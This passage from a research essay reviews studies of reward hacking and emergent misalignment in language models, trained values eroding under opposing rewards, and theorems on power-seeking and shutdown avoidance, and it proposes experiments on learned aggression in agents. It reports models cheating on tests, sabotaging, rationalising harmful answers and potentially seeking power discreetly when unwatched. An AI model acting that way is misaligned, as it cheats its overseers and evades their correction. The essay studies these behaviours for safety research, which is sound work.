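If one answer is right and three follow the hint, the average reward is −0.5. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, the others get about −0.6, and the model learns to prefer the honest answer. If all four follow the hint, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. On a question where the model cheats 95% of the time, it cheats in all four answers 81% of the time. The agent in the first section that never tried the peaceful option had the same problem. After a short round of fine-tuning gave the model some honest answers to learn from, GRPO reduced cheating to 1.3%.

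PEARL also addresses the opposite problem. A model that has mostly stopped cheating rarely begins a cheating answer, so ordinary training gives it little practice at recovering from one. PEARL starts a cheating answer for the model and rewards it for ending honestly. The glass sheet that stopped Solomon's dogs from jumping served a similar purpose.

### Whether the cheating comes back

To test whether the behavior was gone, He and colleagues continued training the models on either the original cheating examples or 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints. Models that had learned to stop cheating through fine-tuning often started again easily. PEARL had the lowest rates of return to cheating in most settings, and its advantage was clearest in GPT-OSS-20B.

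A model's cheating rate just after treatment did not reliably predict how well the change would last. With Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate was 1.6% after PEARL and 3.9% after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model held up better when the researchers retrained both on many cheating examples. Similarly, extra extinction sessions in rats did not measurably weaken renewal.

Cheating that returns after retraining on the cheating examples resembles savings, the faster relearning of a behavior learned before. Establishing savings would require showing that a model that used to cheat learns to cheat faster than one that never did. Comparing suppression methods cannot show this. Cheating that returned after unrelated training would be stronger evidence that the behavior had persisted, since nothing in that training favors cheating.

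These experiments also differ from the end of a shortage because the models learned to cheat by imitating examples, so there was no reward to take away. The researchers then trained them directly against cheating, whereas in extinction an animal's behavior just stops being rewarded. The results show how well opposing training can remove a behavior, but not how long the behavior would last if developers simply stopped encouraging it.

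He and colleagues also studied a behavior with no specific trigger. After training on computer code with security flaws, a model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. They had no hint to target, so they used general examples of safe behavior to suppress it. PEARL was much better than fine-tuning or plain GRPO at preventing this broader misbehavior from returning.

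Rewarded cheating can spread to other misbehavior in a similar way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's programming environments, where those methods earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the researchers had not trained it to do either.

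Later safety training removed only part of the misbehavior. The training used ordinary chat prompts, and afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with tools. Testing it only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem. Similarly, Bouton's rats stopped a learned behavior in one box but resumed it in another.

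This makes the remaining misbehavior look like a disposition triggered by a type of task. The misbehavior had spread to actions that the training had not directly rewarded, which is hard to explain as the pursuit of a current payoff. But the model's weights were fixed during the tests, so it could not have learned from the tests that anything had changed. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training was effective, which suggests the behavior lasted in agentic tasks because the first round of safety training had not covered them.

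### Good behavior under opposing rewards

If trained misbehavior can survive safety training, trained values might also survive rewards for misbehavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first taught the model a constitution, a document that describes how a model should behave. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had neither preference, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

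The model learned first from invented documents about the rules, then from examples of answers that followed them, and finally from rewards for following them. Afterwards, it almost always chose the American company and the listed cheese. The researchers then rewarded it for breaking a rule and compared it with the original GPT-OSS-20B, which received the same rewards.

In one experiment, models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems, and lost rewards for answering harmful requests written in plain language. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the rewritten requests, up from 8%. The models with character training had reached only 60% by then, but they had almost caught up after 120 steps. Also rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, and they ended at 65%.

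The earlier training therefore delayed the new behavior but didn't prevent it. The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was just as slow to change. Any long prior training might have caused some of the delay, for example by making the weights harder to change, as in networks that have lost plasticity.

In the other experiment, the model earned rewards for cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat on such tasks, even when the researchers mixed in rewards for following the constitution.

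The effects of character training persisted more in situations unlike those where the rewards had changed. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models still cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks with an obvious flaw in the scoring. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before, a smaller increase than in the original model. The maze agents likewise kept their preference for a blue diamond when later training included none.

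But a value can also weaken when training doesn't directly oppose it. The preference for America often faded during both kinds of training, although neither rewarded the model for choosing other countries. The simple value-update rule leaves the values of untried actions unchanged. A language model, however, uses many of the same weights for different behaviors, so training one can alter another. Khursheed and colleagues also cite mixed results from other work. In one case, the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training for capability. In another, a small amount of conflicting data erased what a model had learned about its character.

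The reasons behind the rules made little difference. Some models had learned the rules without any reason, some had learned that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and some had learned to derive the other rules from American interests. After 120 steps of rewards for harmful answers, the three groups had overlapping rates of harm. Reminding the models of their constitution, either in their instructions or at the start of their reasoning, did not restore refusals to their earlier level.

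Even so, before 92% of their harmful answers, the models' written reasoning still included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". After the same rewards, the original model's reasoning included such an argument before only 34% of its harmful answers. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model gives an answer, so these arguments may not have caused the harmful answers. But they do show that character training still affected how the models reasoned about harmful requests after it had largely stopped preventing them from answering.

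## Experiments that would tell the two readings apart

The missing experiment would switch agents from scarce to plentiful apples while they keep learning. It needs no new technology and could use Gathering or a similar game with apples and beams.

### The switch experiment

An experimenter trains three groups of agents for two periods of equal length. The first group has scarce apples and then plentiful ones. The second has plentiful apples throughout, which shows how aggressive agents are after the same amount of training without a shortage. The third goes from plenty to scarcity, which shows whether all learned behavior is equally slow to change.

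Each group should contain about 20 populations that train separately, and all three groups should start from exact copies of the same untrained networks. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that copying gives experiments on machines a baseline that experiments on people lack. If copies differ reliably over repeated runs, the cause must be something that happened to them after copying. The experimenter should count populations, not agents, as the sample size, because agents that train together influence one another.

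Apples must be abundant enough to remove the incentive to attack. In the commons game, the abundance resulted partly from the attacks. In this experiment, apples should instead grow back so fast that an attacker gains nothing by removing a rival. To check this, the experimenter can disable one agent's beam in a copy of the population. If that agent's harvest falls, an agent still benefits from attacking.

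All agents should also first collect apples alone, without the beam, on maps with every level of supply. Otherwise the first group, like the scarcity-trained players in the original Gathering study, might not know how to harvest a full map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly tests agents' abilities first, since an agent can fail at a task because it lacks the skill rather than the goal.

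Aggression can be the share of opportunities, meaning moments when a rival is within range, at which an agent fires. The share of the added aggression that remains is then

persistence = (aggression in plenty after scarcity − aggression in plenty after plenty) / (aggression at the end of scarcity − aggression in plenty after plenty)

Suppose the first group fires on 55% of its opportunities at the end of scarcity and on 30% by the end of the plentiful period, while the group that always had plenty fires on 5%. Persistence is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.5, so half of the aggression that scarcity added remains.

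The average of 30% could mean that every population had calmed down halfway, or that half of them were still at 55% and the other half were at 5%, as might happen if fighting and sharing are both stable. The experimenter should therefore report each population separately and measure persistence more than once. If persistence fell from 0.5 to 0.25 over the next few hundred rounds, that would suggest slow learning, whereas a steady 0.5 would suggest that something was keeping the aggression going.

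The third group helps to show whether the first group's aggression fell slowly only because the agents learn slowly in general. If the third group's aggression rises from 5% to 50% during its period of scarcity, it has completed 90% of the change in the time that the first group took to complete half of the opposite one. General slowness would not explain that difference. If it reaches only 30%, slow learning could account for the whole result. A fall slower than the rise would be especially informative because the fall should be easier to learn. An agent that attacks often keeps getting evidence about attacking, while a peaceful agent gets it only when it happens to try.

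### Seven probes, in order

A persistence of 0.5 fits both readings. To tell them apart, the experimenter can run further tests, each on fresh copies of the agents so that no test affects the next.

The first experiment is to switch learning off when scarcity ends and put the agents on maps with a full food supply. If they fire at 10% of opportunities instead of 55%, their policy already adjusts to the food supply. If they keep firing at 55%, the result is ambiguous, because agents with learning switched off cannot learn that attacking no longer benefits them.

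Next, the experimenter signals the change clearly, for example with a blue border that marked maps with fast-growing apples when the agents practiced alone. Agents that stop attacking when the border appears were probably acting on outdated information. Agents that continue may have a disposition to attack, or may never have connected what they learned about apples and about rivals.

Letting learning resume gives the agents a chance to make that connection. If attacks continue, the experimenter can disable the beam long enough for the agents to experience peace, then restore it. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agents that kept avoiding a danger after it had gone recovered when the researcher gradually exposed them to it. If the attacks returned with the beam and then persisted, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

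The fourth experiment moves individual aggressive agents from a population that went through scarcity into one that has always had plenty. If they become peaceful there, their old neighbors were probably keeping them aggressive. The reverse move puts a peaceful agent that has never experienced scarcity into a population that has. If it starts attacking, its new surroundings are enough to produce the behavior.

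The fifth experiment adds a penalty for attacking. In the earlier example from Gathering, an attack gained 1.5 apples under scarcity and lost 5 under plenty. An agent that weighs these payoffs should stop attacking under plenty once it has learned them, even without a penalty. Suppose each attack now loses a further 2 apples, which is more than an attack gained under scarcity. If the agent still attacks, attacking may have become rewarding in itself, as with the mice that pressed a lever for a fight.

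In the sixth experiment, each agent learns on its own that apples no longer earn anything, then meets rivals again with learning switched off. Attacks only ever brought apples, so an agent that takes the apples' value into account no longer has a reason to attack.

Finally, the experimenter makes apples scarce and valuable again, and compares the veterans with newcomers that have only experienced plentiful apples. If the newcomers need 1,000 rounds to reach a given level of aggression and the veterans need 250, the savings are 75%. Some of the savings may come from skill, because hitting a moving rival takes practice. Counting shots rather than hits would reduce this problem, and giving every group target practice before the experiment would reduce it further.

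The table shows what to expect from agents that understand the signal and can learn. "Stop" means attacks fall to the level seen in agents that have always had plenty.

| Probe | Instrumental reading | Dispositional reading | Conditional disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning off, full map | Attacks may stop or continue | Attacks continue | Attacks stop |
| Clear signal of plenty | Attacks stop | Attacks continue | Attacks stop |
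| Learning resumes in plenty | Attacks stop, unless hostile partners still make them pay | Attacks level off above the baseline | Attacks stay at the baseline |
| Peaceful partners | Attacks stop | Attacks continue | Attacks stay at the baseline |
| Fee for attacking | Attacks stop once the fee exceeds the gain | Attacks continue at higher fees | Attacks stay at the baseline |
| Worthless apples, full map | Attacks stop | Attacks continue | Attacks stay at the baseline |
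| Worthless apples, nearly empty map | Attacks stop | Attacks continue | Attacks return |
| Valuable apples become scarce again | Attacks return as they do in newcomers | Attacks were there all along | Attacks return sooner or more strongly than in newcomers |

The instrumental reading and the conditional disposition differ mainly in the last two rows. Savings alone cannot distinguish them, because an agent that remembers being rewarded for attacking can also resume quickly when attacking is rewarded again. The nearly empty map with worthless apples is a better test. It looks like a shortage, but attacking gains nothing, so attacks would return only if the sight of shortage triggers them.

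### Devaluation tests on artificial agents

The tests with worthless apples work only if the agent can combine new information about apples with old knowledge about attacking. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a similar test for artificial agents, though not for aggression. The test is modeled on neuroscientists' experiments on rodents and people. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses an improved version of this experiment. An agent can reach two goals, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2. After it has learned to head for the first, the researchers cut that goal's reward to 1. They then continue training, but start the agent only in a small zone around that goal and end the round if it leaves. The agent can learn about the lower reward but sees nothing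 of the rest of the map. Finally, the researchers switch learning off and start the agent at points all over the map. An agent that combines the new reward with what it learned earlier about the map should now go to the second goal when it starts outside the zone.

Three simple programs had learned the original task about equally well, and all three could predict where their actions led and what they earned, but only one adapted. The second updated its estimates only for its current location, so its values for the rest of the map stayed out of date. The third predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions outside the zone were still based on its old behavior. A fourth program, which made no such predictions, kept going to the first goal. It scored higher than the two predictive programs that failed to adapt, because those two mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal.

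Two deep-learning programs, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed. When they kept their stored experience, they continued to overestimate the reward at the first goal. When the researchers cleared that experience at the switch, the programs learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a memory that would ideally discard only the outdated part. Wan and colleagues also got a simpler program to adapt almost perfectly by changing how it chose which situations to plan for.

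None of these agents had experienced scarcity, and the ones that failed had trained no longer than the one that passed. An agent that fails a devaluation test after scarcity may therefore fail only because agents of its type always do. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a theory that equates goal-directed control with learning a model of the world, and habit with storing values without a model. By that standard, the Q-networks that learned to attack in Gathering would look habitual even after little practice. The switch experiment needs agents that can pass the test for some other well-practiced behavior, such as choosing between two kinds of fruit.

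Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for language-model agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly to earn a reward, and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then makes the reward worthless, either in a separate phase or by announcing that it is worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. The experimenter also checks whether each copy knows which action earns which reward, because an agent that never learned this would also ignore the change.

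A language model might also become aggressive because it has read how people behave after hardship. To check, Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing a "told copy", a copy of the model that reads an account of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy attacks as much as the trained one, the experiment cannot separate the effect of training under scarcity from the effect of reading about it. If the told copy attacks less, the experimenter still has to show that it can use such descriptions in another task. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies that used a machine trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test.

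### The same probes for animals and selected lines

Animals can't be copied, so the experimenter has to divide littermates among the three groups at random and use different animals for different probes. A test lasting a few minutes, with no food at the lever or no rival that reacts, can stand in for a frozen policy, since an animal learns little in that time. Docile strangers can replace old rivals, and a heavy door can make rivals harder to reach. Before testing whether the animals still fight for a food they no longer want, the experimenter must let them eat it while full, as Balleine's experiments with rats showed.

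Bringing the shortage back is the hardest test to interpret in animals, because early hunger can leave them leaner and so in greater need of food. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the animals a sign of shortage, such as an empty food store, just after they have eaten. If animals that went hungry early in life then start guarding food, and littermates that were always well fed do not, greater need cannot explain the difference.

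The first step is to rear lines selected under shortage alongside unselected lines in the same conditions, preferably for two generations, because a mother's diet can affect her young. Moving newborns between mothers of different lines would show whether the mothers' behavior matters. If a difference remains under these controls and appears across several independently selected lines, it is probably inherited. Many animals from a single line count as only one case, since chance alone can make one line aggressive.

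Researchers would then need to test each line with both plentiful and scarce food, to separate an inherited level of the behavior from an inherited response to shortage. Letting individuals learn while food is plentiful would help show whether they inherited the behavior itself or, like the simulated prey, a set of likes and dislikes.

The persistence measure also works across generations. For the flies from crowded populations, the effect of ancestry on feeding rate fell from about 15 bites a minute to 1.5 after 20 generations, a persistence of roughly 0.1. That experiment also included control populations put into bottles with little larval food, equivalent to the third group.

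### Power-seeking as the hard case

Attacking over apples can stop being useful when apples become plentiful, but seeking power may remain useful because control over resources or other agents helps with many goals besides surviving a shortage.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put this idea into mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose one move leads to a single final outcome, while another leaves a choice of three. If the rewards for all four outcomes come from the same random draw, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best one therefore lies behind the second move three times out of four, and an agent that cares only about where it ends up should choose that move for three quarters of randomly drawn rewards. With n outcomes behind the second move, the share is

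n / (n + 1)

The same count works for any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes, 18 put the 10 behind the second move. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" rewards, they are counting reassignments like these. They proved that, under certain conditions on how the moves connect, if the options behind one move include a copy of the options behind another, at least as many reassignments favor the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown usually offers no further options, so agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to do better by avoiding it.

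Plenty does not remove this incentive. Adding 100 to all four rewards makes every outcome better but leaves the best one where it was.

An experimenter could test this with orchards. In each round, an agent either takes one open orchard or seizes a gate that gives it the pick of three others. After this choice, each orchard yields a random number of apples between 0 and 100. The open orchard yields 50 on average and the best of the other three yields 75, so the gate is worth 25 apples. Under plenty, every orchard yields 1,000 more, so the averages become 1,050 and 1,075 and the gate is still worth 25.

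Agents would thus have good reason to seize the gate after the switch, whether they had learned to do so during scarcity or had never experienced it. Suppose the first group seizes it in 90% of rounds at the end of scarcity and in 85% after the switch, while the group with constant plenty does so in 80%. Persistence is again 0.5, but the gap it is measured against is only ten percentage points. Most of the gate-seizing under plenty is unrelated to past scarcity.

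### From the theorem to trained agents

The theorem concerns optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, and trained agents are rarely optimal. It also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to prefer the move with more options if that reward comes from the same random draw either way. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the approach to other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning.

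Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could learn to seek either one. Rewards in situations the agent never met don't affect its training, so the reshuffling argument still applies to them. If the agent can shut down or reach any of n states it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favor avoiding shutdown.

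The theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that the agent is patient. It also assumes that the new situation cannot lead back to any situation from training. A switch from scarce to plentiful apples on a familiar map would usually break this last condition, so the theorem does not predict what agents would do after the switch.

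It is even more doubtful that training selects a goal at random. Most functions that fit a network's training data would do badly on new data, yet trained networks often do well, so training evidently does not select at random among the functions that fit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about people. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of possible crimes does not make them likely to commit one.

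Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. One could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If nine such states replace the single outcome in the first example, the best of the twelve outcomes is in Dreamland three times out of four, so by the same argument agents would tend to give up power. Either it would be easy to lure agents away from power, or the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as disempowering humanity, since an agent can value its options without being willing to do great harm to keep them.

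*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of the idea and argues that it is more likely to predict behavior when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The objections mostly concern which goals future agents will have. They weaken the orchard experiment much less, because the experimenter sets the rewards and can calculate the gate's value.

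### What would remove the incentive

Opening all the orchards to everyone would remove the incentive completely, because the gate would no longer add any options. Limiting how many apples the agent can use would also remove it. If the agent could use only 1,000 apples, every orchard would provide enough under plenty, and it would gain nothing from having three to choose from.

Charging a fee for using the gate is a less reliable way to remove the incentive. An agent that chooses before it knows the yields should stop seizing the gate once the fee exceeds 25 apples. But if it could see the yields first, the gate would be the better choice in 75% of rounds without a fee and in about 50% with a fee of 25. Only a fee of 100, the largest possible gain, would remove the incentive in every round.

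Punishing an agent for being caught at the gate may not remove the incentive either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power often leads to outcomes that earn reward, so negative feedback could teach an agent to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching. Any fee should therefore apply whether or not anyone is watching, and the experimenter should also test the agents where they see no sign of supervision.

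With the orchards open to all, agents that seized the gate for its benefits should stop once they have learned that seizing it no longer brings any. If agents that experienced scarcity keep seizing the gate after ample experience of both seizing it and leaving it alone, and agents that have always had plenty leave it alone, scarcity has probably left a disposition to seek power. If both groups keep seizing it, the cause must be something they share, such as how their networks learn or their long practice at the gate.
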